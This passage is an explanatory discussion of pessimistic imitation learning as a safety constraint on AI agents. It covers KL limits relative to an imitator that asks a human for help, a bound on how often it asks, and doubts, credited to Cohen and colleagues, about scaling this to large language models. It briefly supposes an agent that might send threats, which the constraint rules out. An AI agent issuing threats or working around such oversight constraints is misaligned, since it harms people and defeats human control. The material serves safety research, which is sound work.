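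The probabilities in the last column add up to 0.8, so the imitator on its own would call a person for help in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. If the imitator is instead the reference for a KL limit, any agent that might send a threat has infinite divergence from it, because one plausible model of the person never sends threats. If the true model of the person is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of any action is at most the true one. An agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person.

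An agent constrained to stay close to this imitator must also be able to stop and ask for help, since the constraint may sometimes rule out every action. An earlier theorem limits how often the imitator asks by showing that the cubes of its probabilities of asking, added up over all steps, have a finite total. This allows the probability to fall quite slowly, for example to about 1 per cent after a million steps.

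No one knows how to build a practical version for large language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of imitators might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to endorse it without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Reward-model ensembles didn't meet that standard even for lists and long summaries.
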